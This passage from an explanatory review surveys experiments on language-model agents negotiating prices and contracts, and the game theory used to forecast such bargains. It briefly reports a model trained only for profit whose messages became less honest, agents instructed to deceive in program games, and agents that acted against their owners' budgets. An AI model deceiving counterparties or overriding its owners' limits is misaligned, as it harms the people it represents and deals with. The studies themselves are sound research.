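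*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) adapts the sealed-bid sale. The buyer and seller attach a message to each price, and if the bid is below the asking price, they try again, for up to six rounds. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on cheap goods such as rice and soap. The same model played both sides of each negotiation. Each model negotiated 80 times in each condition, which varied whether both sides, one side or neither knew the other's price limit. A deal was always possible, and only 11 of the 1,600 negotiations ended without one. GPT-5.5 reached a deal every time.

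In Liang and Xu (2026), *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a seller and a buyer negotiate a supply contract that sets a quantity and a payment. The buyer knows whether demand is high or low, but the seller doesn't. Each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with a copy of itself 240 times. Of these 2,160 negotiations, 24 failed, and the three weakest models accounted for 23 of the failures. The three strongest, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, always agreed.

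*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced one side with a program that follows fixed rules for making offers, accepting them and walking away. Each of 13 models negotiated with it 1,800 times, and a deal was possible in 1,200 of those negotiations. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, missed almost half of the possible deals. The other 12 models each closed at least 95 percent of them according to the paper's table, or at least 93 percent according to its text.

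| Test | Negotiations where a deal was possible | Deals missed |
|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues | 10,000 | About 6% |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | 1,600 | 0.7% |
| Liang and Xu | 2,160 | 1.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 12 models | 1,200 per model | 0.1% to 4.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 1,200 | 47.8% |

The rates can't be used to rank the models, because some of the games are easier than others. In the sealed-bid test, the seller's limit for a kilogram of rice was always between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's was always between $2.10 and $3.00. A price of $2.10 would have suited every pair, and the agents had enough information to work this out. The agents in the tournament didn't know whether a deal was possible.

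### Softer bargainers than theory assumes

In theory, hidden information can prevent many more deals than this. In the one-round sealed-bid sale described earlier, buyers and sellers miss 44 percent of the worthwhile trades even in the best equilibrium. But Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* that agents based on Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra traded about 92 percent of the time, above the upper bound of about 74 percent in related theoretical models.

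The comparison is loose because the games differ, and it doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which describes agents that each do as well as they can for themselves. Two agents that ask for less than they could get will close more deals, although either owner might have gained from a tougher agent.

The sealed-bid test gives some evidence that language models are soft in this way. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that, with all five models, an agent that knew the other side's limit got the smaller share of the gains, although standard theory predicts it will take most of them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the buyer got 70 percent of the gains when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller got 68 percent when only the buyer knew both.

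The uninformed agents opened with a price beyond the other side's limit in about two-thirds of the negotiations, compared with 5 to 7 percent when both sides knew both limits. They later made concessions but still finished ahead. The informed agents opened with more moderate prices and conceded more, as if knowing that a deal was possible made them keener to close it. The researchers compare this to Schelling's point that weakness can be a strength in bargaining, since ignorance worked like a commitment to a tough position.

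### How much of the possible gain do they capture?

When two agents haggle over one item, any sale at a price between their limits captures the whole gain, and the price only determines how they split it. The sealed-bid agents therefore captured more than 99 percent of the possible gains on average. In other games, agents can reach a deal and still miss some of the possible gains.

In the supply-contract test, the agents captured 95.4 percent of the possible gains. Failed negotiations accounted for about 1 percentage point of the loss, and contracts for the wrong quantity accounted for the other 3.5. Delay caused much larger losses. Liang and Xu told the agents that a deal would lose 10 to 60 percent of its value each round, depending on the setting. Theory predicts agreement after 1.25 rounds on average, but the agents took about three, and after losses from delay they kept only 66 percent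 of the possible gains. Liang and Xu treat this figure as a stress test, because a round between two language models takes seconds and may cost their owners almost nothing.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and purpose-built programs in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. The players take turns proposing swaps, three times each. The researchers recruited 216 people to play 144 games, then gave the same starting positions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents, which are programs that estimate the other players' values and revise the estimates after every acceptance or refusal.

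| Players | Share of possible gains captured |
|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74% to 80% |
| People and GPT-4o | 54% to 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% to 45% |

The Bayesian agents gained the most, even though others refused many of their proposals. They asked for more than they gave and tried again after a refusal. GPT-4o offered generous trades, sometimes as many as five chips for one, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted them. People mostly proposed swaps of equal numbers of chips, which others refused more often. GPT-4o and the human players ended up with similar totals.

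Counting refused proposals is therefore a poor way to measure failure when the players can make another. Part of the missing 20 percent or more was also unavoidable, because the researchers measured gains against what a planner who knew every player's values could achieve. Both language models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

### A market with real owners

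In the experiments so far, the researchers invented the limits, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that traded for real people. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees, gave each a $100 budget, and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to sell or buy. Their agents then traded on the company's messaging system without consulting them, and the employees later exchanged the goods in person.

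The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. Most of the items went unsold, but some may have had no buyer at any price the owner would accept, so we can't tell from this how many deals the agents missed. To count missed deals, the researchers would have needed to know what each employee would really have paid or accepted for every item.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets with simulated trades. In two of them, it randomly gave about half the employees a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Employees with the stronger model completed about two more deals each. The stronger model also got better prices. For example, it sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. An item was about seven percentage points more likely to sell if the stronger model offered it,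 but this difference could have been due to chance.

### Why do the agents miss deals?

An agent may miss a deal because it took a reasonable gamble, because it reasoned badly or stuck rigidly to a price, or because its owner told it to hold out. The deal rate alone doesn't show which of these was the cause.

Some refusals probably raise an agent's average gains. Against the scripted negotiator, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 missed 4.9 percent of the possible deals, while Claude Opus 4.7 missed 1.8 percent. But GLM-5.1 kept 72 percent of the gains when it agreed, compared with 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. With missed deals counted as zero, GLM-5.1 still averaged more, at 68.6 percent against 66.0. It could have missed up to 8.5 percent of the deals before losing this lead. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro missed almost none but kept only about 52 percent. These averages show that a tougher agent can do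 better overall, but they don't show that each of its refusals was sensible.

Zhang and colleagues separate bad reasoning from reasonable uncertainty more directly. They wrote the scripted negotiator's rules, so they can calculate how well the best possible strategy would do against it. They test each model in three ways. In the first, the model must infer the other side's limit, urgency and style from its offers and messages. In the second, it gets the correct probabilities for these traits. In the third, it gets the traits themselves.

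If giving the model the correct probabilities helps, it was drawing poor conclusions from what it saw. If only revealing the full truth helps, it had too little evidence. If it still does badly when it knows everything, it can't use the information. For GPT-4o-mini, 98 percent of the shortfall remained even after the researchers revealed the other side's traits. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20, the correct probabilities added little, but revealing the traits closed nearly all of the gap, so most of their shortfall came from real uncertainty. However, the method measures lost profit, and strong models lose more profit by agreeing to poor prices than by missing deals.

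Rigid bargaining is another possible cause. *LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, compared four language models with people, measuring how fast each negotiator gave ground and how rigid its concessions were. People adjusted smoothly to the situation, while the models opened at the extreme end of the range of possible agreements and aimed for a fixed point, whether their position was strong or weak. More capable models did not negotiate better than less capable ones.

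An extreme opening doesn't always prevent a deal, though. As a seller in the tournament, o3 opened at three times its own limit on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. But o3 then conceded faster than any other seller and closed 95.6 percent of its deals, the highest rate for a seller. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded the least as a seller and closed the fewest deals, 91.7 percent. Among buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the fastest but also missed the most deals, apparently because it walked away sooner. With only five models, these patterns can't establish what caused the failures.

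The owner's instructions are hard to rule out as a cause of missed deals. Bergemann and colleagues gave all their agents the same advice on opening aggressively and on when to walk away. That advice can't explain the differences between the models, but it might explain the overall rate of missed deals.

Studies that compared instructions found a clearer effect on price than on whether the agents agreed. Liang and Xu varied how patient each side was supposed to be. These settings accounted for 90 percent of the variation that their design could explain in how the agents divided the gains, but the share of negotiations that ended in agreement stayed between 98.0 and 99.4 percent. In Anthropic's market, employees who asked for aggressive bargaining were no less likely to sell their items, and they got no better prices once the researchers had adjusted for their higher asking prices. However,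 the employees chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggressive bargaining may have differed in other ways.

The laboratory tests also leave out a mistake that real owners could easily make, which is giving their agent the wrong limit. The researchers treat the limit in an agent's instructions as its owner's true limit. If a seller overstates her minimum, her agent may turn away a buyer who could have paid her true minimum. Both agents will have followed their instructions, and the usual measure would not count this as a missed deal because it relies on the stated limits.

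| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Too little information | Reveal the other side's limit and see whether the refusals stop |
| Poor reasoning | Use a scripted opponent and compare the agent with the best possible strategy |
| Instructions to be tough | Assign different instructions at random to the same model with the same limit |
| Overstated limits | Find out separately what the owner would really accept |

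Comparing the results with equilibrium can also rule out some causes of failure. In the supply-contract game, rational agents always agree in equilibrium, so hidden information about demand can't by itself explain the 24 failures. An agent might still have had a good reason to refuse if it expected the other side to depart from the equilibrium and offer better terms later. In two of the 11 failures in the sealed-bid test, both sides knew both limits, so hidden limits can't explain those two failures. They are consistent with the two sides making incompatible demands in the final round.

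### Agents that agree too readily

Some agents make the opposite mistake and accept a deal that is worse for them than no deal. In the supply-contract test, the three weakest models did this in 19.2 percent of their negotiations, although they had instructions to refuse any contract that would lose money. They made this mistake six times as often as they failed to agree. The middle group made it 0.6 percent of the time, and the strongest models never did.

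An agent's opponent can make it more likely to accept a losing deal. In the third of the tournament where no deal could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 as a seller sold below its limit 2.3 percent of the time on average, but 11.5 percent against o3. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate against o3 was 9.5 percent. When o3 played against itself, neither side accepted a losing deal. The scripted negotiator put less pressure on its opponents, and 12 of the 13 models never agreed to a losing deal with it. The other, Qwen3.6-Plus, did so about once in 600 negotiations.

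Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes similar failures in *The Automated but Risky Game*, a study of AI agents in consumer markets. One buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone, but his or her agent agreed to pay $900, apparently because that was below the usual price of $1,000. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 percent more than they would have if the two agents had been equally capable, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14 percent of their profit. In Anthropic's market, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

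An agent can also miss a better deal by accepting a profitable one too early. In one chip-trading game, a player made a swap worth $1.80 and then lacked the chips to accept the next offer, which was worth $2.00. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-4o often lost better trades this way.

These failures make a high deal rate hard to interpret, because an agent that accepted every offer would never miss a deal but would negotiate terribly.

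### Training for profit can bring breakdowns back

Developers will probably want agents that drive harder bargains than an ordinary chatbot. Two of the studies trained small models to do this, and both found that it could lead to fewer deals.

Bergemann and colleagues first trained two Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This roughly doubled the share of the gains the models captured when they agreed, but they closed fewer deals. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results as it practises. The models closed more deals again but lost some of their gains in price. According to the researchers, the rewards did not distinguish between walking away sensibly and accepting a bad deal.

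Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B only for its own profit. Training it as a buyer or a seller moved prices in its favour and made its messages less honest, as rated by another language model. One trained seller pushed the average price above what the buyer could afford, so the buyer lost money. When the researchers trained one model to play both sides against itself, it favoured the seller instead of settling on an equal split. It also closed fewer deals, and in some conditions the pair lost up to 14 percent of the available gains as a result.

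Messages sometimes kept such negotiations from collapsing. In one condition, a seller trained for profit closed 63 percent of its deals when the agents could write to each other, but only 2.5 percent when they could exchange only prices. The researchers trained just one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so a stronger model might learn when to stop pushing for a better price. But these results show that the low failure rates of ordinary models can rise when developers change what they reward.

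### What if the agents could not back down?

In nearly all these tests, an agent that asks for too much can ask for less in the next round. In the sealed-bid game, when neither side knew the other's limit, Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 4.8 of the six available rounds to reach a deal. At most a quarter of those deals could have come in the first round, even if all the others took six, so at least three-quarters of the negotiations started with incompatible prices.

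Those agents might have opened more cautiously if they had only one chance to agree. But a deal rate of 97.5 percent after six rounds mostly measures how well the agents recover from incompatible offers. Agents that had bound themselves to their first prices could not have recovered. The results are therefore good evidence about ordinary haggling, but weak evidence about Schelling's incompatible commitments or two programs that both hold out.

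Researchers have begun to test language models in program games, though mostly on problems of trust. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first checked whether models could understand the programs. They asked models whether each of 239 programs that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers scrambled all the names in the code.

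They then had agents based on another model, Kimi K2, write programs that could read each other's code. The agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. After each of ten rounds, the agents could study their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. Some had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so honestly, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents included feints in their programs but did not score much better than their opponents.

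Reading another agent's code is useful only if an agent can interpret it reliably. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's code. Analysing the code was so error-prone that the top finishers ignored it. In the paper's own game, players write their strategies in ordinary prose, and a language model interprets them. This may make strategies easier to read, but in a dictator game one player decides how to divide the money, so there is no deal for the other to refuse.

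Neither the Prisoner's Dilemma nor the Coin Game is a bargaining problem, because mutual cooperation is the obvious target in both. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* goes beyond simple matrix games by having agents gather food on a grid, but that task is cooperative too. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists research in which GPT-4 and other older models, playing without code, did worse than people when interests diverged in Battle of the Sexes, the usual name for the concert game.

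Researchers could test this more directly by having current models write programs for the Scheduling Game and counting how often both programs hold out for their own slot. They could then let the models add a renegotiation program and check whether they miss fewer meetings or hold out more often.

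## What can an observer predict about a bargain between AI agents?

Until researchers run such experiments, an observer can forecast a bargain between two AI agents only from theory, the agents' code or records of other negotiations. Theory looks the most promising because its two best-known bargaining models each predict a single outcome.

### Two theories that always predict a deal

The Nash bargaining solution is the split that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. If A and B are dividing 10 units and would each get nothing without a deal, the solution gives them 5 each. If A has an outside offer worth 4 units, the product becomes (x − 4)(10 − x), where x is A's share. This is largest when A gets 7 and B gets 3.

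Rubinstein (1982) modelled the haggling itself in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. A proposes a division, and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, B makes the next proposal, and they take turns until one accepts. In the best-known version, each round of delay multiplies the value of any deal by d, a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose that whoever proposes keeps a share x. By refusing, the responder could become the proposer and get x in the next round, which is worth dx now. The proposer therefore has to leave the responder dx and need not leave more:

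1 − x = dx, so x = 1/(1 + d)

If each round of delay reduces the deal's value to both agents by 10 percent, the first proposer gets about 53 percent and the responder accepts at once. As that loss approaches zero, the split approaches 50–50. Being more patient also increases an agent's share. If each round of delay reduces the deal's value by 10 percent for A and 20 percent for B, A gets 71 percent when it proposes first and 64 percent when B does.

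The two theories sometimes predict different outcomes. In Rubinstein's game, A's outside offer of 4 units changes nothing, because A would get more than 4 by staying and B knows it, so the forecast is close to 5–5 instead of 7–3. The way delay reduces each party's payoff can matter even more. Rubinstein proved that if each round costs each party a fixed amount instead of a percentage, a first proposer with the lower cost takes everything, even if the difference is one cent.

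Both theories predict a deal every time because of what they assume. Nash's conditions exclude breakdown from the start. Rubinstein's players know each other's preferences, take turns, cannot bind themselves to refuse, and correctly predict each other's strategies. When later researchers relaxed assumptions of this kind, the single outcome often disappeared or the parties no longer agreed at once:

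- The game can have several equilibria if the parties' own choices determine what happens while they disagree, as when a union can strike during talks. Busch and Wen (1995) showed this in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*.
- In *Simultaneous Offers* (1990), both sides make offers at the same time through representatives with limited flexibility, which can lead to costly delays.
- A buyer may suspect that the seller already knows how much he values the object. Feinberg and Skrzypacz (2005), in *Uncertainty about Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining*, found a class of equilibria in which this suspicion makes delay certain.
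- Delay can occur even when both sides know all the payoffs, are rational, and are unsure of each other's play only after a surprise move, according to Friedenberg (2019), in *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty*.

Deadlines can overturn the prediction of Rubinstein's model, in which patience determines the split. In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, Sandholm and Vulkan (1999) studied agents that each have a secret deadline. An offer to share suggests that the proposer's deadline is close, so the other agent does better by waiting. Any deal between rational agents therefore gives everything to one side, and in most cases patience has no effect.

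### How many outcomes does rationality allow?

In the game of written demands, an observer cannot use theory to predict a unique outcome. Every exact split is an equilibrium, and if the agents' beliefs about each other may be wrong, each can rationally demand any whole number of units from 1 to 9, which allows 81 pairs of demands.

| Total demanded | Number of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 9 | An efficient deal |
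| Less than 10 | 36 | A deal that leaves units unclaimed |
| More than 10 | 36 | No deal |

An observer who knows only that both agents are rational can't put a probability on a breakdown. We can't infer a risk of 36 in 81 from these counts, because the pairs need not be equally likely.

An observer can sometimes predict how the parties would share the gains but not whether they will agree. In Rasmusen's model of toughness, the parties always split equally if they reach a deal. Their risk of failing is 1/(k + 1), where k describes how sharply extra toughness raises the danger, so an observer who doesn't know k can't predict how often talks will fail. The risk is 50 percent if k is 1, 17 percent if k is 5, and 5 percent if k is 19.

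### When a small change in belief decides the outcome

The Scheduling Game shows how sensitive a forecast can be. Each side gets 3 if it holds out and the other gives way, and 1 if it gives way itself. Now suppose that a failure to meet costs each side L, where the earlier version had no such cost. If side 1 believes that side 2 will give way with probability q, holding out is better when

3q − L(1 − q) > 1, so q > (1 + L)/(3 + L)

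If L is 0, the threshold is one-third, as before. If L is 7, it is 80 percent.

Suppose L is 7 and side 2 has already committed to holding out. If side 1 puts q at 79 percent, it expects 0.90 from holding out, so it gives way and they meet. At 81 percent it expects 1.10, so it holds out and both sides lose 7. An observer would need to know side 1's belief to within about a percentage point to forecast this bargain.

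A more harmful breakdown raises the threshold for holding out, so fewer agents should hold out, but each clash does more damage. The agents' beliefs determine which effect is larger. The table assumes the two sides form their beliefs independently. It counts only clashes in which both hold out, and measures each side's loss against the payoff of 1 it could have had by giving way.

| Each side's belief that the other will give way | Clashes if L = 0 | Average loss | Clashes if L = 7 | Average loss |
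|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 100% | 1.00 | 0% | 0 |
| Equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100% | 44% | 0.44 | 4% | 0.32 |
| Always 90% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 8.00 |

Raising the cost of a breakdown prevents every clash between moderately confident agents, but makes clashes between very confident ones eight times as harmful.

The agents' beliefs may also change with L. If a breakdown would be terrible for side 2, side 1 has more reason to expect side 2 to give way. Suppose that raising L from 0 to 7 also raises q from 30 to 85 percent. Side 1 would give way at L = 0 but hold out at L = 7. An observer who looked only at the threshold would have expected the higher L to make side 1 less willing to hold out.

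### What the code leaves open

An observer who could read both agents' code might not have to guess at their beliefs. In the simplest case, where both programs follow fixed rules and always finish, the observer can run them against each other with the right inputs and see what happens.

If the programs choose at random, an observer who reads their code can predict only the probability of each outcome. In the earlier example, where two agents each mixed demands of 30 and 70, an observer who knew both programs completely could work out that they clash 33 percent of the time. To predict whether they clash in a particular negotiation, the observer would also have to see the random numbers.

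The right inputs can also be hard to obtain, because an agent built on a language model responds to its owner's instructions, the other side's messages and anything it looks up during the talks. No general method can predict from code alone what every possible program will do, so the observer may have to run the whole negotiation to learn how it ends.

A program may also behave differently if someone inspects it. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands more if Bob read it before committing himself. An observer who tests the program against a Bob who hasn't read it might see it demand 5 units and wrongly expect it to demand the same from a Bob who has. The observer could discover this condition by reading the program, but would still need to know whether Bob will read it before committing himself.

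Limits on computing time also make a bargain harder to predict, because they can change how the agents negotiate. *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents* (Larson and Sandholm, 2002) describes two delivery companies that could save mileage by pooling their trucks. Good routes are so hard to find that neither company's agent can finish before the deadline. At each step, an agent can work on its own routes, the other company's routes or a joint plan, and then one agent may propose a payment for cooperating. Neither agent can see what the other has been working on.

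In general, neither agent makes an offer before the deadline, because an early offer would reveal something about the plans its sender has found. The agent that will receive the final offer spends all its time on its own routes, because a better plan lets it insist on a higher payment. The agent that will make the offer may spend some of its time on the other company's routes, to estimate the payment the other agent will insist on.

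Suppose A makes the final offer and has found a joint plan worth 20. A's own plan is worth 5, and A thinks B's own plan is equally likely to be worth 8 or 12.

| A's offer to B | B accepts | A expects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half the time | 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.5 |
| 12 | Always | 8 |

A should offer 8, so the deal fails half the time, although the joint plan is always worth more than the two separate plans combined. Larson and Sandholm conclude only that the agents may or may not agree at the deadline. To predict the outcome, an observer would need both programs, both companies' delivery orders, any random numbers the programs used in their search, and the number of steps each agent could complete. The same two programs might agree on slow computers but not on fast ones.

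### Predicting from past behaviour

An observer who can't see an agent's code can still study its past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how much that behaviour can reveal about an agent that understands its usual surroundings and always picks the action it expects to be best.

One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Observers know exactly how each treatment works out for ordinary patients, but they want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit all the data, and a different treatment is better for the new patients under each. The observers can't tell which model the AI has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose. In other cases, observers can rule out some of the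 AI's choices, and occasionally all but one. They can usually rule out more if the new conditions were already common in the data.

A high-stakes bargain unlike any the agents have faced would be a new condition of this kind. Ordinary haggling is more predictable. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, tried to predict the moves of 91 negotiating agents built by student teams, without seeing their prompts or code. Their predictor used records of 13 language models playing the same games, along with a few earlier games by the agent being predicted. It also ran the conversation so far through a small language model and used that model's internal activity rather than its own guess.

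Given 16 of an agent's games, the predictor could usually distinguish offers the agent would accept from those it would refuse. When given an accepted offer and a refused one, it rated the accepted offer as more acceptable about 83 percent of the time when the agents were dividing a sum of money and 85 percent when they were negotiating a price, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the agents were dividing $10,000, the predictor's typical error in predicting the agent's next offer was $473. Asking a larger language model directly for the predictions worked less well.

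This accuracy is useful to a merchant who negotiates thousands of times, but a prediction about any one bargain could easily be wrong. The students' agents could also revise their offers over several rounds, and they had no reason to mislead the predictor.

### Forecasting ranges, rates and directions

An observer can often predict a range of outcomes without being able to predict the exact one. If A knows it can get 4 units elsewhere, a competent A won't accept less than 4. If both sides in the Scheduling Game use renegotiation programs with the guaranteed minimum described earlier, the observer can predict that each will get at least 1, even without knowing whose slot they will choose.

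It is easier to predict how often negotiations will break down than whether a particular one will. In most recent tests, agents reached agreement more than 90 percent of the time, which is a reasonable forecast for similar models bargaining under similar rules. Totals can also vary less than the behaviour that produces them, as they did between people and GPT-4o in Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game.

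Theory can suggest which way an outcome will move when conditions change. In Rubinstein's model, a party gets more if it becomes more patient, and in Nash's solution, it gets more if its disagreement payoff rises. But language models don't always behave as these theories predict. The models that Shah and colleagues tested made extreme opening offers even from a weak position, and in the sealed-bid test, agents that knew the other side's limit got the smaller share.

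Researchers can also use experiments to estimate which way a factor shifts the outcome. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models. More capable models produced larger joint gains, but they also took more from weaker opponents. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help it. Shah and colleagues had found no improvement with better models, but they compared only four, so the larger study is stronger evidence that capability matters. A gap in capability had less effect in negotiations over a treaty than in the other two games.

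### Starting from beliefs or from records

There are two main ways to make such forecasts without assuming that the agents will reach an equilibrium or agree. One, which DiGiovanni recommends, is to treat each agent as an individual making a decision under uncertainty. The observer asks what the agent might plausibly believe about the other, where those beliefs would come from, and which commitment the agent would expect to do best given them. Relevant evidence includes which deals stand out as obvious and which habits training or competition would have favoured.

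Suppose an observer estimates from this analysis that each side in the Scheduling Game puts q between 40 and 70 percent. If a breakdown carries no extra penalty, both sides will hold out. With a penalty of 7, neither will. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50 percent, which is inside the estimated range, so the observer can't tell. Rough estimates of the agents' beliefs are therefore enough for a forecast if the whole range falls on one side of the threshold.

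DiGiovanni thinks an observer who predicts that Bob will ignore an offer of a safe Pareto improvement should explain why Bob would expect to do worse by responding to that particular offer. DiGiovanni sees no obvious reason why Bob would expect this, and warns against replacing the analysis with slogans, such as saying that Bob "reasons as if he moves first" and concluding that he will ignore any such offer because responding would mean moving second.

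In the other method, empirical game-theoretic analysis, researchers have a chosen set of agents play each other many times, enter the average payoffs in a table, and look for equilibria in it. *Self-Confirming Price Prediction Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions* (2012) used at least a million simulated auctions for each combination of bidding strategies. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, applied the method to language models that divide a set of items, counting each model's whole way of negotiating as one strategy.

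The following table uses invented averages for the ten-unit game. Each owner can send either a firm agent or a flexible one.

| | B sends the firm agent | B sends the flexible agent |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends the firm agent** | 1.0, 1.0 | 6.5, 3.2 |
| **A sends the flexible agent** | 3.2, 6.5 | 4.8, 4.8 |

An observer who knows which agents will meet can forecast their average result, including the effects of their mistakes, without a theory of how they reason. But the owners also have to choose which agents to send. Each wants to send the firm agent if the other sends the flexible one, and the flexible agent if the other sends the firm one. The table therefore has two equilibria without random choice, each favouring a different owner, and the observer can't tell from the table which one the owners will reach.

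Real tables can have the same problem. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) compared six strategies for language models that set prices in competing shops, and found two equilibria based on different strategies. Other tables give a clearer answer. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) tested a simple strategy that does not model its opponents. The strategy beat the winners of three international competitions for negotiating programs. It also formed an equilibrium, so an agent whose opponents all used it could not gain by switching to any rival strategy in the analysis.

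Such an equilibrium covers only the strategies in the table, and someone may later write a better strategy. Empirical analysis therefore suits markets where the same agents meet often. For a single bargain between new and powerful systems, there may be no relevant matches to record, so an observer would have to rely more on reasoning about beliefs. An observer can also combine the methods. If 60 percent of agents in the records gave way, and the agents have seen those records too, 60 percent is a sensible first estimate of q.

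### Why keep equilibrium models?

DiGiovanni argues that researchers should stop assuming AI bargainers will play a Nash equilibrium, partly because people often don't. But people may be a poor guide to language models. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* reviews fifteen studies that compared the two in strategic games, and concludes that the models tended to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to Nash equilibrium than people. This is only weak support for assuming equilibrium play, since a fair or cooperative choice may depart from equilibrium. Several of the studies also used models as old as GPT-3.5.

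Equilibrium models can also predict that some deals fail, as they do in the equilibria described earlier for the sealed-bid sale and for demands chosen at random. An observer can therefore study some breakdowns while still assuming that the agents predict each other correctly on average.

These models also provide a standard for judging results. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) uses the work of Nash and Rubinstein as a benchmark for the deals that language models reach. If two agents fall short of the benchmark, researchers can look for the cause, even if they never expected the agents to meet it.

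Equilibrium matters most when the agents can learn of the forecast and still change their plans. Suppose an observer announces that A and B will both demand 7. If the agents believe this, each will want to switch to 3, and the forecast will be wrong. If the observer instead announces that A will demand 7 and B will demand 3, neither gains by changing its demand, so the announcement may help bring about that outcome. A public forecast of the agents' demands can remain correct once they believe it only if those demands form an equilibrium. But an agent that has already committed can't act on the forecast, and one that fears losing bargaining power may choose not to read it.
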